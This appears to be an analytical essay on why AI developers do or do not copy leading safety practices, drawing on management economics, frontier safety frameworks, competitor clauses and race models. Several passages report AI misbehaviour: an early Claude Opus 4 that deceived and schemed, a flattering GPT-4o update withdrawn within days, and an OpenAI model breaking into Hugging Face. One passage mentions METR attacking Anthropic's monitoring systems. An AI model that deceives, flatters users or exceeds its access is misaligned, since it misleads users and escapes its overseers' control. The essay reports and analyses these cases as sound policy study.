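Public documents mostly give a developer an outline to copy: which risks to test for, where to set thresholds and who makes the decision. To put this into practice, the developer also needs good test questions, ways to draw out a model's full ability, and examples of attacks to train its filters on. Developers have reasons to keep much of this private, because it could help attackers and competitors. The Frontier Model Forum's *Implementing Frontier AI Frameworks* explains how member companies choose risks and thresholds, but leaves methods for testing particular risks and building safeguards to separate technical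 reports.

The Forum also has a private channel. In March 2025 its members signed an agreement to share information voluntarily. Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Information Sharing* lists three kinds:

- flaws in models and their safeguards, including "jailbreaks", which are ways of getting a model to ignore its restrictions;
- threats, such as who is trying to break into or manipulate models, and how;
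- capabilities that could cause large-scale harm, such as help with weapons or cyberattacks.

Members have used the agreement to exchange security vulnerabilities, collections of jailbreaks and improved safety protocols, according to Frontier Model Forum's *Progress Update*. Outsiders can't easily judge how much this amounts to because the full agreement is not public, as a participant in an online discussion of unpublished safety research noted in *The Frontier Model Forum exists in part to solve exactly this problem*. The same participant thought that companies might share sensitive research more readily with one another than with the world.

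The channel connects companies that already know the most. The Forum still had only six members when its executive director testified to a congressional subcommittee in June 2026 (Meserole, 2026). The other six companies with frameworks do not belong to it, and neither do Mistral, Z.ai, Alibaba and DeepSeek. Non-members can read what the Forum publishes, but they do not automatically receive the jailbreaks and threat reports that members send one another.

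In May 2026 the Frontier Model Forum (2026) described wider exchanges, in which developers would also share findings with governments and with experts in fields such as cybersecurity. It called for clearer protections for those who share. The Open Secure AI Alliance, a broader industry group, had more than 120 members by August 2026 (SiliconANGLE, *Open Secure AI Alliance proposes SAFE guidelines as membership tops 120*, 2026). It has proposed a Shared AI Findings Exchange, through which companies would share intelligence about threats involving AI agents (Muncaster, *NVIDIA Group Proposes SAFE Initiative for Agentic Threat Intel Sharing*, 2026). The exchange could reach many companies that the Forum does not, though it would cover only part of what a safety team needs to know.

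The leaders may also start writing down more of what they do. The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported in September 2026 that the three companies hoped to launch a safety standards body by early 2027, without government oversight. According to *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026), the companies would model it on FINRA, the private body that regulates American stockbrokers. Common standards would give other developers something more definite to copy than twelve different policies, but those developers would still need people who know how to apply the standards.

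Missing know-how plausibly explains weak safeguards against misuse, because much of the useful detail is private. But it is a poor explanation for weak governance, which has the widest gap between the median framework and the peer ceiling even though anyone can read about G42's risk committee or Anthropic's anonymous reporting channel. Scores are also very uneven among the Forum's own members, who can share more than anyone else. A company's incentives and its ability to change are more likely explanations for these gaps than ignorance.

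### Whether the leaders' practices are worth copying

A developer that has read all the frameworks might still decline to copy them because nobody has shown that they work. Economists have had a similar argument about how factories are managed. On what Bloom and colleagues call the "design" view, firms adapt their management to their circumstances, so a low score for management practices can reflect the right choice. For instance, if a firm promotes managers for measurable output, they may neglect safety maintenance, which is harder to measure. Promoting by length of service would earn a low score but might avoid this problem.

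The Indian experiment is strong evidence against the design view for weaving, because firms that adopted the standard practices became more productive. But the same practices may not help everywhere. Bloom and colleagues also discuss Rasul and Rogger's study of 4,721 Nigerian civil service projects, in which organisations with higher management scores were less likely to complete their projects. Rasul and Rogger favoured the explanation that close monitoring had reduced officials' own motivation. Their study was not an experiment, however, so other differences between the organisations could explain the result.

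No randomized experiment has tested whether safety frameworks work at AI companies. The Frontier Model Forum says developers have limited evidence about how their models could lead to extreme harm. Their risk estimates are mostly qualitative, and the numbers they do use often come from experts' judgement rather than past accidents. The Forum's members are still working out how to test whether safeguards are effective. A smaller company could reasonably worry about spending scarce staff time on a procedure that reassures people without protecting them.

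This objection is strongest against thresholds for events that have never happened, and weaker against practices whose immediate results a company can check. METR spent three weeks attacking Anthropic's monitoring systems and found real faults, whether or not fixing them averted a disaster. A developer can try such an exercise on its own systems, as the mill owners tried maintenance on a few looms.

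The Indian results also suggest distinguishing firms that reject a practice after trying it from firms that have never tried it. Most of the owners who thought a practice would not be profitable had never tested that belief. By 2017, plants had dropped about 4% of practices because managers had decided they were not worthwhile, which is a better-informed reason. Likewise, an AI company that tests its model thoroughly and finds it far below a dangerous threshold has good reason to skip the most expensive safeguards. The four companies that failed the Future of Life Institute's risk assessment have published little evidence of testing that would justify that choice.

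## Practices that depend on trust and skill inside the firm

Some firms know that a practice works and want to adopt it, but can't carry it out. For many years the American department store Nordstrom gave new staff a one-page handbook whose only rule was "Use good judgment in all situations." Its sales staff reputedly took back snow tyres, which Nordstrom does not sell, and drove for hours to deliver clothes in time for a family occasion. A competitor could easily copy the handbook, but copying it would not produce that service.

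Gibbons and Henderson (2012), in *Relational Contracts and Organizational Capabilities*, try to explain why firms can fail to catch up even when they admit they are behind, are spending heavily to improve, and belong to industries that agree on what good practice is. They argue that many valuable practices require people to do things that nobody can specify in advance. For example, the drug company Merck wanted its researchers to behave almost like academics while still finding drugs it could sell, but it could not use a formula to set how many papers or conferences that meant.

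A firm can't enforce such behaviour in court, and a bonus tied to a simple measure would encourage people to aim for the measure instead of the behaviour. The firm has to rely on a relational contract, an informal understanding that each side keeps because the other would later stop cooperating if it didn't. People must believe and understand the promises in it, conditions that Gibbons and Henderson call credibility and clarity.

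### When a promise is worth keeping

Credibility has a simple mathematical form. Let C be what a firm earns each year while it keeps a promise to its staff, D what it earns in the year it breaks the promise, and P what it earns each year afterwards, once staff have stopped cooperating. D is larger than C, and C is larger than P. If r is the yearly rate at which the firm discounts future earnings, keeping the promise pays when C + C/r is greater than D + P/r, which simplifies to

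r < (C − P) / (D − C)

Suppose a factory owner promises not to cut jobs when workers suggest ways to save labour. The factory earns $10 million a year while workers share their ideas. If the owner used the ideas to dismiss people, the factory would earn $16 million this year but only $7 million a year afterwards, because the remaining workers would keep quiet. Breaking the promise therefore gains $6 million once and loses $3 million every later year. The limit is 3/6, so the owner should keep the promise if r is below 50%. If breaking the promise would instead bring in $40 million this year, the one-time gain would be $30 million and the limit would fall to 3/30, or 10%.

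The chance that the relationship will end also raises r. An owner who faces 5% interest and a one-in-ten chance each year of selling the factory has an r of about 17%. That owner would keep the promise in the first case but break it in the second, where the temptation is much larger. A long record of kept promises under small temptations is therefore weak evidence that the owner will keep a promise under a much larger one.

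Gibbons and Henderson cite evidence that people and governments behave roughly like this. In one laboratory experiment, players cooperated more when the game was more likely to continue. A study of 161 countries from 1960 to 2006 found 98 nationalisations of foreign-owned oil assets, and governments were more likely to seize them when oil prices were high.

### When people misunderstand the promise

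The formula assumes that everyone knows what counts as keeping the promise. When the Swiss bank Credit Suisse bought the American investment bank First Boston, it paid bonuses in line with other banks' for two poor years. In the third year First Boston improved but did worse than its competitors. Its bonuses rose but stayed below theirs, and many prominent bankers left. First Boston's bankers thought the rule was to match the market, while the Swiss thought it was to pay for performance. Until then the two rules had produced the same bonuses, so nobody had noticed the disagreement.

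Even a long-standing understanding between a firm and its workers may not cover a new situation. Lincoln Electric, an Ohio manufacturer of welding equipment, had paid discretionary bonuses for decades when losses abroad wiped out record earnings at its Cleveland plant. The company had never had to decide whether the bonuses depended on Cleveland's profits or the whole company's. It chose Cleveland's and borrowed money to pay the bonuses.

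Besides their own tasks, employees need to know what their managers could do to break the understanding, how tempted the managers would be, and what would follow. This is hard to learn from experience, because when everyone cooperates, nobody sees what happens after a betrayal. Learning can also cause losses. In a model that Gibbons and Henderson describe, a manager can't tell an honest failure from idleness and has to punish both, so it can be better to stop trying new ways of working before finding the best ones. Two identical firms can end up with permanently different levels of cooperation through luck alone.

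Gibbons and Henderson present all this as a hypothesis that still needs careful testing. Their main examples are famous firms, and such cases usually allow more than one explanation.

### What General Motors could and could not copy

In 1986 General Motors' plant in Framingham, Massachusetts, took 31 hours to do a standard set of assembly work that Toyota's Takaoka plant did in 16, and Framingham's cars had almost three times as many assembly defects. GM had plenty of money to invest, and between 1980 and 1985 it spent over $45 billion on acquisitions and automation, more than Toyota and Honda together were then worth.

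One of Toyota's best-known tools was the andon cord, a rope beside the assembly line that a worker pulls to call a supervisor to a possible problem. If the supervisor can't solve it quickly, the line may stop, which can cost thousands of dollars a minute. The rope is easy to copy, but workers who expect to be punished won't pull it, and workers who want a rest may pull it when nothing is wrong. Supervisors can betray workers' trust by scolding people who pull the cord or by using their suggestions to cut jobs. Workers and supervisors need a shared understanding of which problems justify a stop and what happens to someone who makes an honest mistake.

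GM had an unusually good view of how Toyota did this. In 1984 the two companies began production at New United Motor Manufacturing (NUMMI), a joint venture that Toyota ran in a plant GM had closed in Fremont, California. *The 'Learning Bureaucracy'* (Adler, 1992) is a study of the plant based on interviews with managers, workers and union officials. About 85% of the workers had worked for GM at Fremont, and the same union represented them.

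| | Fremont under GM | NUMMI |
|---|---|---|
| Absenteeism | about 25% | 2.5% on average |
| Grievances | over 700 outstanding at closure | about 30 filed in four years |
| Engineers who set work methods | 82 | none |
| Productivity | among the worst in GM | best in the US within two years |

Work at NUMMI was more regimented than it had been under GM, with tasks specified down to the second and the gesture. A visitor could see the regimentation, but it was harder to see that teams of workers wrote the standards themselves and could propose changes. Critics called the system "management by stress", and everyone Adler spoke to agreed that people worked harder than before. Even so, most of the critics inside the plant objected to how managers applied the system rather than to the system itself. Adler interviewed only about 16 people and let managers review the interviews before publication,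 although the managers asked for no changes.

NUMMI made its promises credible by keeping its commitment to avoid layoffs when doing so was expensive. Many workers had doubted that commitment. Sales then fell short, and the plant cut its production schedule three times in 1987, but it laid off no shop-floor workers. Instead, it sent them to training, gave them maintenance work that contractors had been doing, and had some help plan production of the next model.

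At its other plants, GM began by copying what it could see at NUMMI. Jeffrey Liker, a professor who advised the company, recalled that a vice-president ordered a manager to photograph every square inch of NUMMI and make his own plant look the same. Some GM plants installed andon cords, but supervisors yelled at workers who pulled them. At a parts plant in Trenton, New Jersey, managers asked workers for suggestions and trained them to chart quality. The workers produced a great many suggestions and charts, but nobody had the job of reading them, and the workers soon gave up. GM's history with its union made matters worse. In 1984 the company told the union it wanted teams and joint problem-solving, but a leaked memo then suggested that it planned to use the new contract to cut jobs.

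GM eventually learned. Inkpen (2005), in *Learning through alliances*, found that GM's quality and productivity improved steadily relative to its main rivals, and that knowledge from NUMMI was a key reason. Labor Notes' *'This American Life' on Auto Workers* goes further, disputing the popular story that American carmakers never adopted Toyota's methods. Still, GM did not have most of those methods in place across the company until well into the 2000s, about twenty years after NUMMI opened, and it went bankrupt in 2009.

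The delay had causes besides distrust. GM's managers spent years denying that Toyota was better. Toyota's practices also depended on one another, so a plant that adopted only some of them might gain very little. Andon cords, for instance, work poorly without teams to respond to them. We can't tell from NUMMI which of these causes mattered most, because Toyota brought in the whole system and a new relationship with the workforce at the same time.

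### Why practices get stuck inside one company

Rivalry and secrecy matter less when one part of a company copies another, but copying can still be difficult. In *Exploring Internal Stickiness*, Szulanski (1996) studied 122 attempts to transfer 38 practices within eight large companies, including Chevron, Kaiser Permanente and Rank Xerox. The practices ranged from software development procedures to costing methods. He sent questionnaires to the unit that had the practice, the unit receiving it and a third party, and got 271 back.

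He then measured how strongly nine possible barriers were associated with difficulty. Three mattered most:

- The receiving unit lacked the knowledge to recognise, absorb and use the practice (a weight of 0.53).
- Nobody fully understood why the practice worked (0.34).
- The two units had a distant or difficult relationship (0.33).

The recipient's lack of motivation had a weight of 0.18, and the source's only 0.05. Not knowing how to do what they were attempting held back the units in this sample more often than jealousy between departments or resistance to outside ideas, which many managers blame.

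The result has limits that matter for AI. Szulanski chose companies that had strong incentives to transfer practices and were already trying to, so he was very unlikely to find that indifference was the main obstacle. Missing answers reduced his main analysis to 87 questionnaires, although the same three barriers ranked highest when he used 142. He also had difficulty finding failed transfers, and his data show association rather than cause.

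A company that tailors a practice before adopting it may make it harder to adopt. In *Stickiness and the Adaptation of Organizational Practices*, Jensen and Szulanski found that adaptation made cross-border transfers harder, contrary to what they had expected. One plausible reason is that people who do not yet understand why a practice works can't tell which parts they can safely change.

Safety practices can spread well when a programme deals with relationships as well as rules. The physician Peter Pronovost devised a five-step checklist to prevent infections from catheters, the tubes that doctors place in large veins. The checklist came with regular data on results and a programme to improve teamwork. Gibbons and Henderson report that in 108 intensive care units in Michigan, the median infection rate fell from 2.7 per 1,000 catheter-days to zero within 18 months, and that the improvement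 lasted at least three years. The study compared the same units before and after the changes, so it can't show how much the checklist would have achieved on its own.

### The authority to delay an AI release

An AI safety team that can delay a release is much like a factory worker who can pull an andon cord to stop the production line. Stopping is expensive, the evidence is often ambiguous, and whoever raises the alarm depends on the people it inconveniences. A rival can copy the formal arrangements from a published framework, but not the expectations that make them work.

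| What a rival can copy | What staff must also believe |
|---|---|
| A named officer who must approve a release | The chief executive will accept a refusal in the week a competitor launches |
| A risk committee | Its members will hear bad news early enough to act |
| An anonymous reporting channel | Someone will act on a report and will not hunt for its author |
| A threshold that triggers safeguards | An unclear test result is a reason to test further, not to proceed |

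Governance scores mostly measure the arrangements in the left-hand column. These still help. A public rule that an officer must approve each release makes it more embarrassing to overrule that officer, which lowers D in the formula. But D can rise quickly when a competitor is about to launch, so a team that has won many small delays can't be sure of winning a large one.

When OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, in April 2025, it had not settled how much an expert's unease should count against good test results. Some expert testers said before the launch that the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but other tests and trials with users looked good, so OpenAI went ahead. The new version flattered users so heavily that the company withdrew it within days. OpenAI later called the launch the wrong decision and promised to let such concerns block a release even when the measurements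 looked good.

A warning about Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 had a better outcome. Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, tested an early version and advised against releasing it because it deceived and schemed too often. Anthropic trained the model further and published the advice when it released the later version in May 2025. Anthropic had its own reasons to fix the problem, so the case is weak evidence of how it treats advice it would rather not hear. In July 2025 OpenAI postponed an open-weight model for more safety tests and released it the following month. Outsiders can't tell whether a safety team had insisted on the delay or executives had wanted it anyway.

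When OpenAI restructured in October 2025, it agreed with the attorneys general of California and Delaware that its board's safety committee could halt a release. Even with this formal power in place, an engineer with a worrying result must still judge whether raising it will do any good. The committee also cannot act on a danger that nobody has noticed, as happened when an OpenAI model broke into Hugging Face.

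Companies can also disturb these understandings without overruling anyone. In February 2026 OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team, which had worked on explaining the company's purpose to staff and the public, and called this a routine reorganisation. The team did not control releases, so disbanding it removed no formal safeguard, but a reorganisation can still break up informal agreements. When GM reorganised its car divisions in 1984, managers no longer knew which colleagues they could trust to cut through red tape, and work slowed down. Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause, also in February 2026, and staff had to work out whether the company had revised that promise for good reasons or would revise others when they became inconvenient.

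These cases are a skewed sample, because disputes that end in a resignation often become public, while a warning that staff heed early may never do so. The cases can show how a safety team's authority succeeds or fails, but not how often each happens.

### Whether people carry practices with them

A company could acquire unwritten knowledge by hiring people who already have it. Gibbons and Henderson cite several studies in which the movement of key people was correlated with firms' access to knowledge and their performance. AI researchers change employers often. Former OpenAI staff founded Anthropic in 2021, and in February 2026 OpenAI hired a new head of preparedness from Anthropic to lead its work on severe risks.

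GM's experience suggests that this works slowly. The first advisers who came back from NUMMI were isolated and could not pass on what they had learned, according to a summary of Inkpen (2008), *Knowledge Transfer and International Joint Ventures*. Their colleagues had no shared language for it and did not agree that they needed it. Inkpen concluded that a company could overcome such barriers by transferring knowledge systematically. The methods eventually spread through GM largely as managers trained at NUMMI and at Saturn, GM's experimental car company, moved into more of its plants.

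A new head of safety can bring test methods, a sense of which results are alarming and experience of how another company handled a dispute. But the new employer's staff still have to see how the company responds when that person says no. A single hire can't easily ask former colleagues for help, because they work for a competitor and owe it confidentiality. A company would probably learn more by hiring several people who have worked together and giving them real authority. Toyota did something similar at NUMMI, where it brought in its own managers and sent American trainees to Takaoka.

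Staff moves between firms can also concentrate a practice instead of spreading it. Jan Leike, who had helped lead OpenAI's team for controlling future superhuman AI, resigned in May 2024, saying that safety had taken a back seat to products. He joined Anthropic the same month. People who care most about having their warnings heeded have good reason to join companies that they think already listen, so the companies that most need these people may find them hardest to hire.

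## Why a firm may choose not to copy a practice it understands

A developer can understand the leading firms' safety practices, employ people who could carry them out, and still decide that they cost too much. That decision may be sensible for the company but bad for everyone else. If someone used an AI model to make a biological weapon, most of the victims would have no connection with the developer, and the developer would not pay for most of the damage. Economists call a cost or benefit that falls on others an externality.

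### When a safeguard pays for itself

A firm that cares only about its profits adopts a safety practice if

s·Δ·H + r + π·f ≥ c

- H is the harm an accident would do and Δ is how much the practice lowers the yearly chance of one, so Δ·H is the expected harm avoided each year.
- s is the share of that harm the firm would bear itself, for example through lawsuits or lost business.
- r is the reward from customers, staff and investors, such as extra sales or easier hiring.
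- π·f is the expected penalty for not adopting: the penalty f times the chance π of having to pay it.
- c is the yearly cost, including delays and lost sales.

Suppose a set of safeguards would prevent $100 million of expected harm a year and cost $30 million a year, and the firm would bear 10% of that harm. Without rewards or penalties, the firm would spend $30 million to save $10 million, so it declines. It would need rewards or penalties worth another $20 million a year to adopt the safeguards. Society would gain a net $70 million a year if it did.

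The share s differs between practices. If a thief steals a model's weights, much of the loss falls on the company that paid to train it, so protecting the weights is partly in its own interest. That may be one reason, along with security teams' long experience, why the peer ceiling is 74% for security measures but only 40% for safeguards against misuse.

The share also depends on the size of the company, because a firm can't lose more than it is worth. A developer worth $5 billion that caused $500 billion of damage would bear at most 1% of it, even if a court held it fully responsible. Small developers therefore have less financial reason to prevent the worst accidents than larger companies, which could lose far more, although their founders may care about strangers and act as if s were higher.

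Some practices require little money but reduce a company's control. A contract clause could let outside evaluators publish freely, but an unfavorable report could embarrass the company or help someone sue it. Appointing a risk officer who can block a release adds only one salary, but it takes away a good deal of the chief executive's freedom. This could explain why companies copy so little of each other's governance.

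A precise promise is also easier to break than a vague one. California can fine a company for violating its own framework, so the company's lawyers have a reason to prefer "may" to "will". Nathan Calvin, an AI safety advocate, has complained that Anthropic was the first company to write a second, weaker framework for legal compliance, with no binding rules on how it uses its models internally. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, replied that the company needed the flexibility. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) covers the exchange.

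### When a rival offers the same model without safeguards

Now suppose a rival offers an equally capable model with no safeguards. Most of the people the first firm turns away switch to the rival, so the first firm's safeguards prevent only a tenth of the harm they otherwise would. If both firms had safeguards, nobody could switch, and the safeguards would prevent the full $100 million in harm. The table shows what one firm's decision is worth in each case.

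| | Harm avoided | Firm's own saving | Shortfall | Net gain to society |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No rival has a comparable model | $100m | $10m | $20m | $70m |
| The rival's model has no safeguards | $10m | $1m | $29m | −$20m |
| The rival has already added safeguards | $90m | $9m | $21m | $60m |

In the second row, the safeguards cost society more than they save, so a firm that says its own restraint would achieve little may well be right. But its rival can say the same, and neither will start, although together they could spend $60 million to avoid $100 million of harm. Even the second firm to adopt, whose decision does the most good, would lose $21 million by doing so.

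The problem gets worse with more firms. Each of ten developers could truthfully say that guarding its own model would prevent almost none of the harm, even though the ten together made all of it possible.

This reasoning applies only to harms that people could cause with another model instead. When OpenAI's unreleased model broke into Hugging Face, the existence of other unguarded models didn't reduce the damage. The reasoning also requires the rival's model to be about as capable, so a developer with a long lead over open-weight models can't apply it to its newest abilities.

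### Clauses about competitors

Several companies' frameworks include this reasoning. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework Version 3.1* (2026) describes the safety of frontier AI as "a global public good" and warns that some safeguards will protect society only if all the relevant organisations provide similar protection. When Google DeepMind judges whether the remaining risk of misuse is acceptable, it considers what other public models can do and how well their makers guard them. If similar models have few safeguards, it treats the risk added by its own release as probably low.

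The company does not list rivals' models as a consideration when it deploys a model that could speed up AI research. Part of the danger is that such a model could act against its makers' wishes, so leaving out rivals' models fits the distinction between harms that can move to another model and harms that can't. When protecting model weights, however, the company may accept security that only matches what others apply to similar models.

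*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues), the source of the percentage scores, found related clauses at Meta and Anthropic. OpenAI's framework also has one.

| Framework | How it takes competitors into account |
|---|---|
| Google DeepMind, version 3.1 (April 2026) | Counts the abilities and safeguards of other public models when judging misuse risk |
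| Meta (2025) | Applies its threshold only if the model would "uniquely enable" a threat |
| OpenAI, version 2 (April 2025) | May adjust its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk model without comparable safeguards |
| Anthropic, version 2.2 (May 2025) | Might lower its required safeguards if rivals lack them, since its own model would then add little risk |
| Anthropic, version 3.4 (July 2026) | Promises to delay a highly capable model if it is clearly ahead, or if every close rival has strong safeguards |

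Stelling and colleagues note that if one developer lowers its standards, the baseline falls for every company that measures itself against its rivals. But a company that ignores its rivals may lose sales and influence without making the world any safer.

OpenAI's version tries to limit how far safeguards weaken. Before it relaxes a requirement, the company says it will confirm that the risks have changed, announce the adjustment, check that it does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's. These conditions make it harder for OpenAI to weaken its safeguards quietly, although the company itself decides whether it has met them.

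### Frameworks that became vaguer

Two companies loosened commitments in their frameworks in 2025. One was xAI, which in February had committed to have outside experts attack its safeguards and to notify law enforcement immediately in certain cases. By August it had dropped the commitment to outside testing of safeguards and said only that it "may" notify law enforcement and "may" give outside testers and government agencies fuller versions of its publications.

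Version 2.0 of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, published in February 2025, described one danger level for AI research as a substantial acceleration over the pace of 2020 to 2024, for example a doubling. Version 3.0, published that September, referred instead to "historical rates" and dropped the example. It also replaced the names of three internal councils with "appropriate governance function" and, for the first time, let the company use a comparison with competitors to justify a release.

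Competition is an obvious explanation for these changes but not the only one. A company may learn that it set a threshold badly, or it may simplify a public document without changing how its staff work. Neither company published reasons that would let an outsider tell which explanation is right. Google DeepMind has since tightened parts of its framework, though the clause about competitors remains. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a review of the April 2026 version, welcomed the addition of lower danger levels that trigger earlier action and the stronger security against insiders and well-funded criminals, but found the new governance section thin.

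### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic's first scaling policy required it to stop training more powerful models if its safety procedures could not keep up. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) still contained "a public commitment not to train or deploy" models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards. Version 3, which took effect in February 2026, distinguishes between the measures Anthropic plans to take whatever its rivals do and those it thinks the whole industry should take, which it says it cannot commit to alone.

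Anthropic's recommendations for the industry differ most clearly from its own commitments for a model that could help a well-funded team develop new biological weapons. It recommends security that would probably have to reach the fourth of five levels defined by RAND, an American research organisation. Its own commitment is to maintain protections at least as strong as its current ones, apply them to more kinds of use, and advise governments on policy. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in effect since July, still separates the recommendations from the commitments.

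Anthropic gave three reasons for the change. First, its test results had become ambiguous. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer show that the risk was low, but a long laboratory trial had not shown that the risk was high either. Second, governments had moved slowly, and the political mood had turned against regulation. Third, the strictest safeguards looked impossible for one company to achieve. RAND describes its fifth level of security as "currently not possible". Anthropic says it could have defined its higher safety levels loosely enough to comply with them, but this would have defeated their purpose.

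The policy relies more directly on the argument that if one company paused alone, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". Anthropic adds that this had not yet happened but looked likely enough to prepare for. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reported that an executive told TIME that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

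Not all three reasons show a lack of incentive, since ambiguous tests and impossible security standards would trouble even a company with no competitors. The argument about rivals is also weaker for Anthropic's existing safeguards against chemical and biological misuse, which the company kept and says it put in place alone and at reasonable cost.

Critics objected mainly to the broken promise. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a defender of the change accepted that Anthropic was responsible for the impression that it had tied itself to the mast. One critic replied that employees had used that image with him more than a dozen times and told him to hold the company to it. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Mowshowitz reported that some observers now gave no weight to any AI company's safety commitments, and asked why anyone else should make a commitment that Anthropic could not.

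The critics have a point. A promise to pause matters most when keeping it would hurt the company. If the company may drop the promise then, rivals can't rely on it when deciding whether to pause too.

Anthropic did keep some conditional promises. If it has clear evidence that it is well ahead with a highly capable model, it will delay until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. A highly capable model here is roughly one that can automate AI research or dramatically speed it up. If every competitor that has such a model, or is about to, can already make that argument, Anthropic will delay until it can too. This second promise follows the third row of the table, where one firm's safeguards do much more good because its rival has them too. But the promise doesn't apply if even one of those competitors can't make the argument, and Anthropic concedes that it often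 won't have enough information to know which situation it is in.

The Future of Life Institute found that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had also weakened or abandoned pledges to pause unilaterally. In 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI both endorsed the option of slowing or pausing frontier development, and Google DeepMind's chief executive said he would support a pause. All three made this conditional on well-funded companies in several countries, including China, stopping at the same time under terms that everyone could verify, and none offered to go first.

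### A model of a safety race

*Racing to the Precipice* (2016), by Nick Bostrom, Stuart Armstrong and Carl Shulman, models a simple version of this problem. Several teams compete to build the first very powerful AI, and only the first one matters. Each team has a level of capability, which depends partly on luck, and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1, which is the probability that its AI will not cause a disaster. Each unit of safety reduces a team's capability by one unit, and the team with the most remaining capability wins.

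A team values its own safe victory at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival's safe victory at 1 − e, where e is what Armstrong and his colleagues call enmity. A team with e = 0 does not mind who wins, while a team with e = 1 considers a rival's safe victory as bad as a disaster.

Take two teams that know each other's capability. The leader is ahead by L and chooses safety x. The team behind can accept defeat, which is worth x(1 − e), or cut its own safety to just under x − L and win, which is worth about x − L. Cutting safety is the better choice when

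x − L > x(1 − e), or x > L/e

The leader therefore can't choose a safety level above L/e without giving its rival a reason to overtake it. With a lead (L) of 0.2 and e = 1, the limit is 0.2 and the chance of disaster is at least 80%. With e = 0.5, the limit rises to 0.4 and the chance of disaster can fall to 60%. If the teams are level and each cares at all about winning, the limit is zero for both.

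More teams make the race more dangerous. Suppose capabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, e is 1, and no team knows any team's capability, including its own. Each of n teams then chooses a safety level of 1/n, so the chance of disaster is 50% with two teams and 80% with five. A wider spread of capabilities makes the race safer, because lowering safety is then less likely to change who wins.

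Competing teams can face a higher risk of disaster when they know one another's capabilities. In a model with two teams, the chance of disaster is 50% if neither knows anything about their capabilities. If both know exactly where they stand, the average chance rises to 67%, because teams that are nearly level cut safety the most. AI companies can learn much the same information about one another from public benchmarks.

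In this model, a disaster harms the teams as much as anyone, so there is no externality. Rivalry alone is enough to make them take risks that they all regret. A real company that bears only part of the harm has a further reason to take such risks, because others bear the rest.

However, the model relies on very strong assumptions. It assumes that safety always slows development, although in practice some safeguards slow it very little, and work that makes an AI system follow instructions also makes it a better product. It also assumes a single race with one winner, while real developers release a new system every few months and can respond to what others did last time. In the model, a careless company that finishes second does no harm, but in reality its product would be on sale alongside the winner's. The percentages therefore don't reliably indicate the actual risk. The relation between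 lead and safety is more useful, and it matches Anthropic's promise to delay only if the company is well ahead.

### Whether leaders can start a race to the top

Anthropic's founders believed that competition could also improve safety. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei calls this a "Race to the Top", in which a leading company shows that a responsible practice is possible and market pressure pushes others to match it. When a recruit joins Anthropic because of a practice, he asks them to give that reason to the companies they turned down. After a few such messages, he says, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. He says he sometimes sees a similar effect with customers and the media.

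In the adoption condition, the leader raises r for every other firm. A firm that would lose $20 million on a set of safeguards might still adopt them if it would otherwise lose a dozen researchers worth more than that.

There is some evidence that rivals respond. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted similar frameworks within months of Anthropic's, and some companies have since added filters against biological weapons like the ones Anthropic uses. OpenAI now scores slightly higher than Anthropic for risk assessment in the Future of Life Institute's index, partly because it uses a broader set of tests and more varied outside testers. In a race to the top, rivals could overtake the leader on safety in this way.

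It is harder to show that recruits or customers caused any of this. Governments were asking for such policies at the same time, and most of the twelve frameworks appeared around a summit deadline. Amodei's account is the only direct evidence that recruits played a part, and he has an interest in the conclusion. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, likes the idea but suspects that some candidates praise a practice to fit in at Anthropic, which would lead other companies to overestimate its importance.

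Setting an example also continues to cost the leader money. Amodei lists choices that cost Anthropic money, including strict biological filters, a delayed release of its Mythos model, support for California's safety law and a refusal to sell to companies based in China. Calvin lists contrary evidence, including $500 billion in computing deals, heavy spending on automating AI research and the rewritten policy. Mowshowitz accepts that the sacrifices were real, but thinks other considerations compelled the company to make several of them.

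The clearest test so far came on 30 November 2026, when Anthropic announced that it would delay its next model by at least six weeks, without waiting for its rivals to do the same. In *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, Nolan (2026) reports that the company postponed training to improve its security and the model's alignment. In *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, Johnson (2026) describes a delay to public release and limits on staff use. Anthropic is also moving more than 100 additional employees, including several senior leaders, from building models to safety and security work.

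A company that copied its competitors in everything would not have done this. Anthropic's shares rose about 7% when the market opened, so investors did not punish it either. But one morning's trading in a newly listed company is weak evidence that investors reward caution. They may have welcomed a sign that the next model was powerful, or reacted to other news.

Amodei's proposals also show that a company will do much less alone than it proposes for all developers. He wants developers to wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days, before using a significantly more powerful model to help build the next one. Anthropic will try a 14-day wait on its own.

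Customers probably reward safety practices that protect them more than those that protect outsiders from the gravest harms. A business that lets an AI agent work on its files has good reason to pay for one that doesn't delete them. The same business gains almost nothing from a filter that stops strangers from using AI to make weapons, and it loses something whenever that filter blocks a legitimate biology question.

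Careful companies cannot depend on goodwill from governments either. When Anthropic released Fable 5 in June 2026 with safeguards that its more dangerous predecessor had lacked, the US Commerce Department ordered the model suspended within days on national security grounds, according to the Future of Life Institute. Anthropic had earlier lost a Pentagon contract for refusing to allow unrestricted use of its model. Careful companies may still gain when lawmakers make their practices mandatory, since they have already paid much of the compliance cost that their competitors still face.

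The most serious objection to the strategy is that it speeds up the race it is meant to make safer. Amodei concedes that a company at the front has more influence on the others but also accelerates the whole field. Mowshowitz argues that by racing towards more powerful AI, Anthropic leads others to do the same, which isn't worthwhile if even its own precautions are inadequate. Amodei replies that AI's risks depend on how companies build it, and that others would build it anyway.

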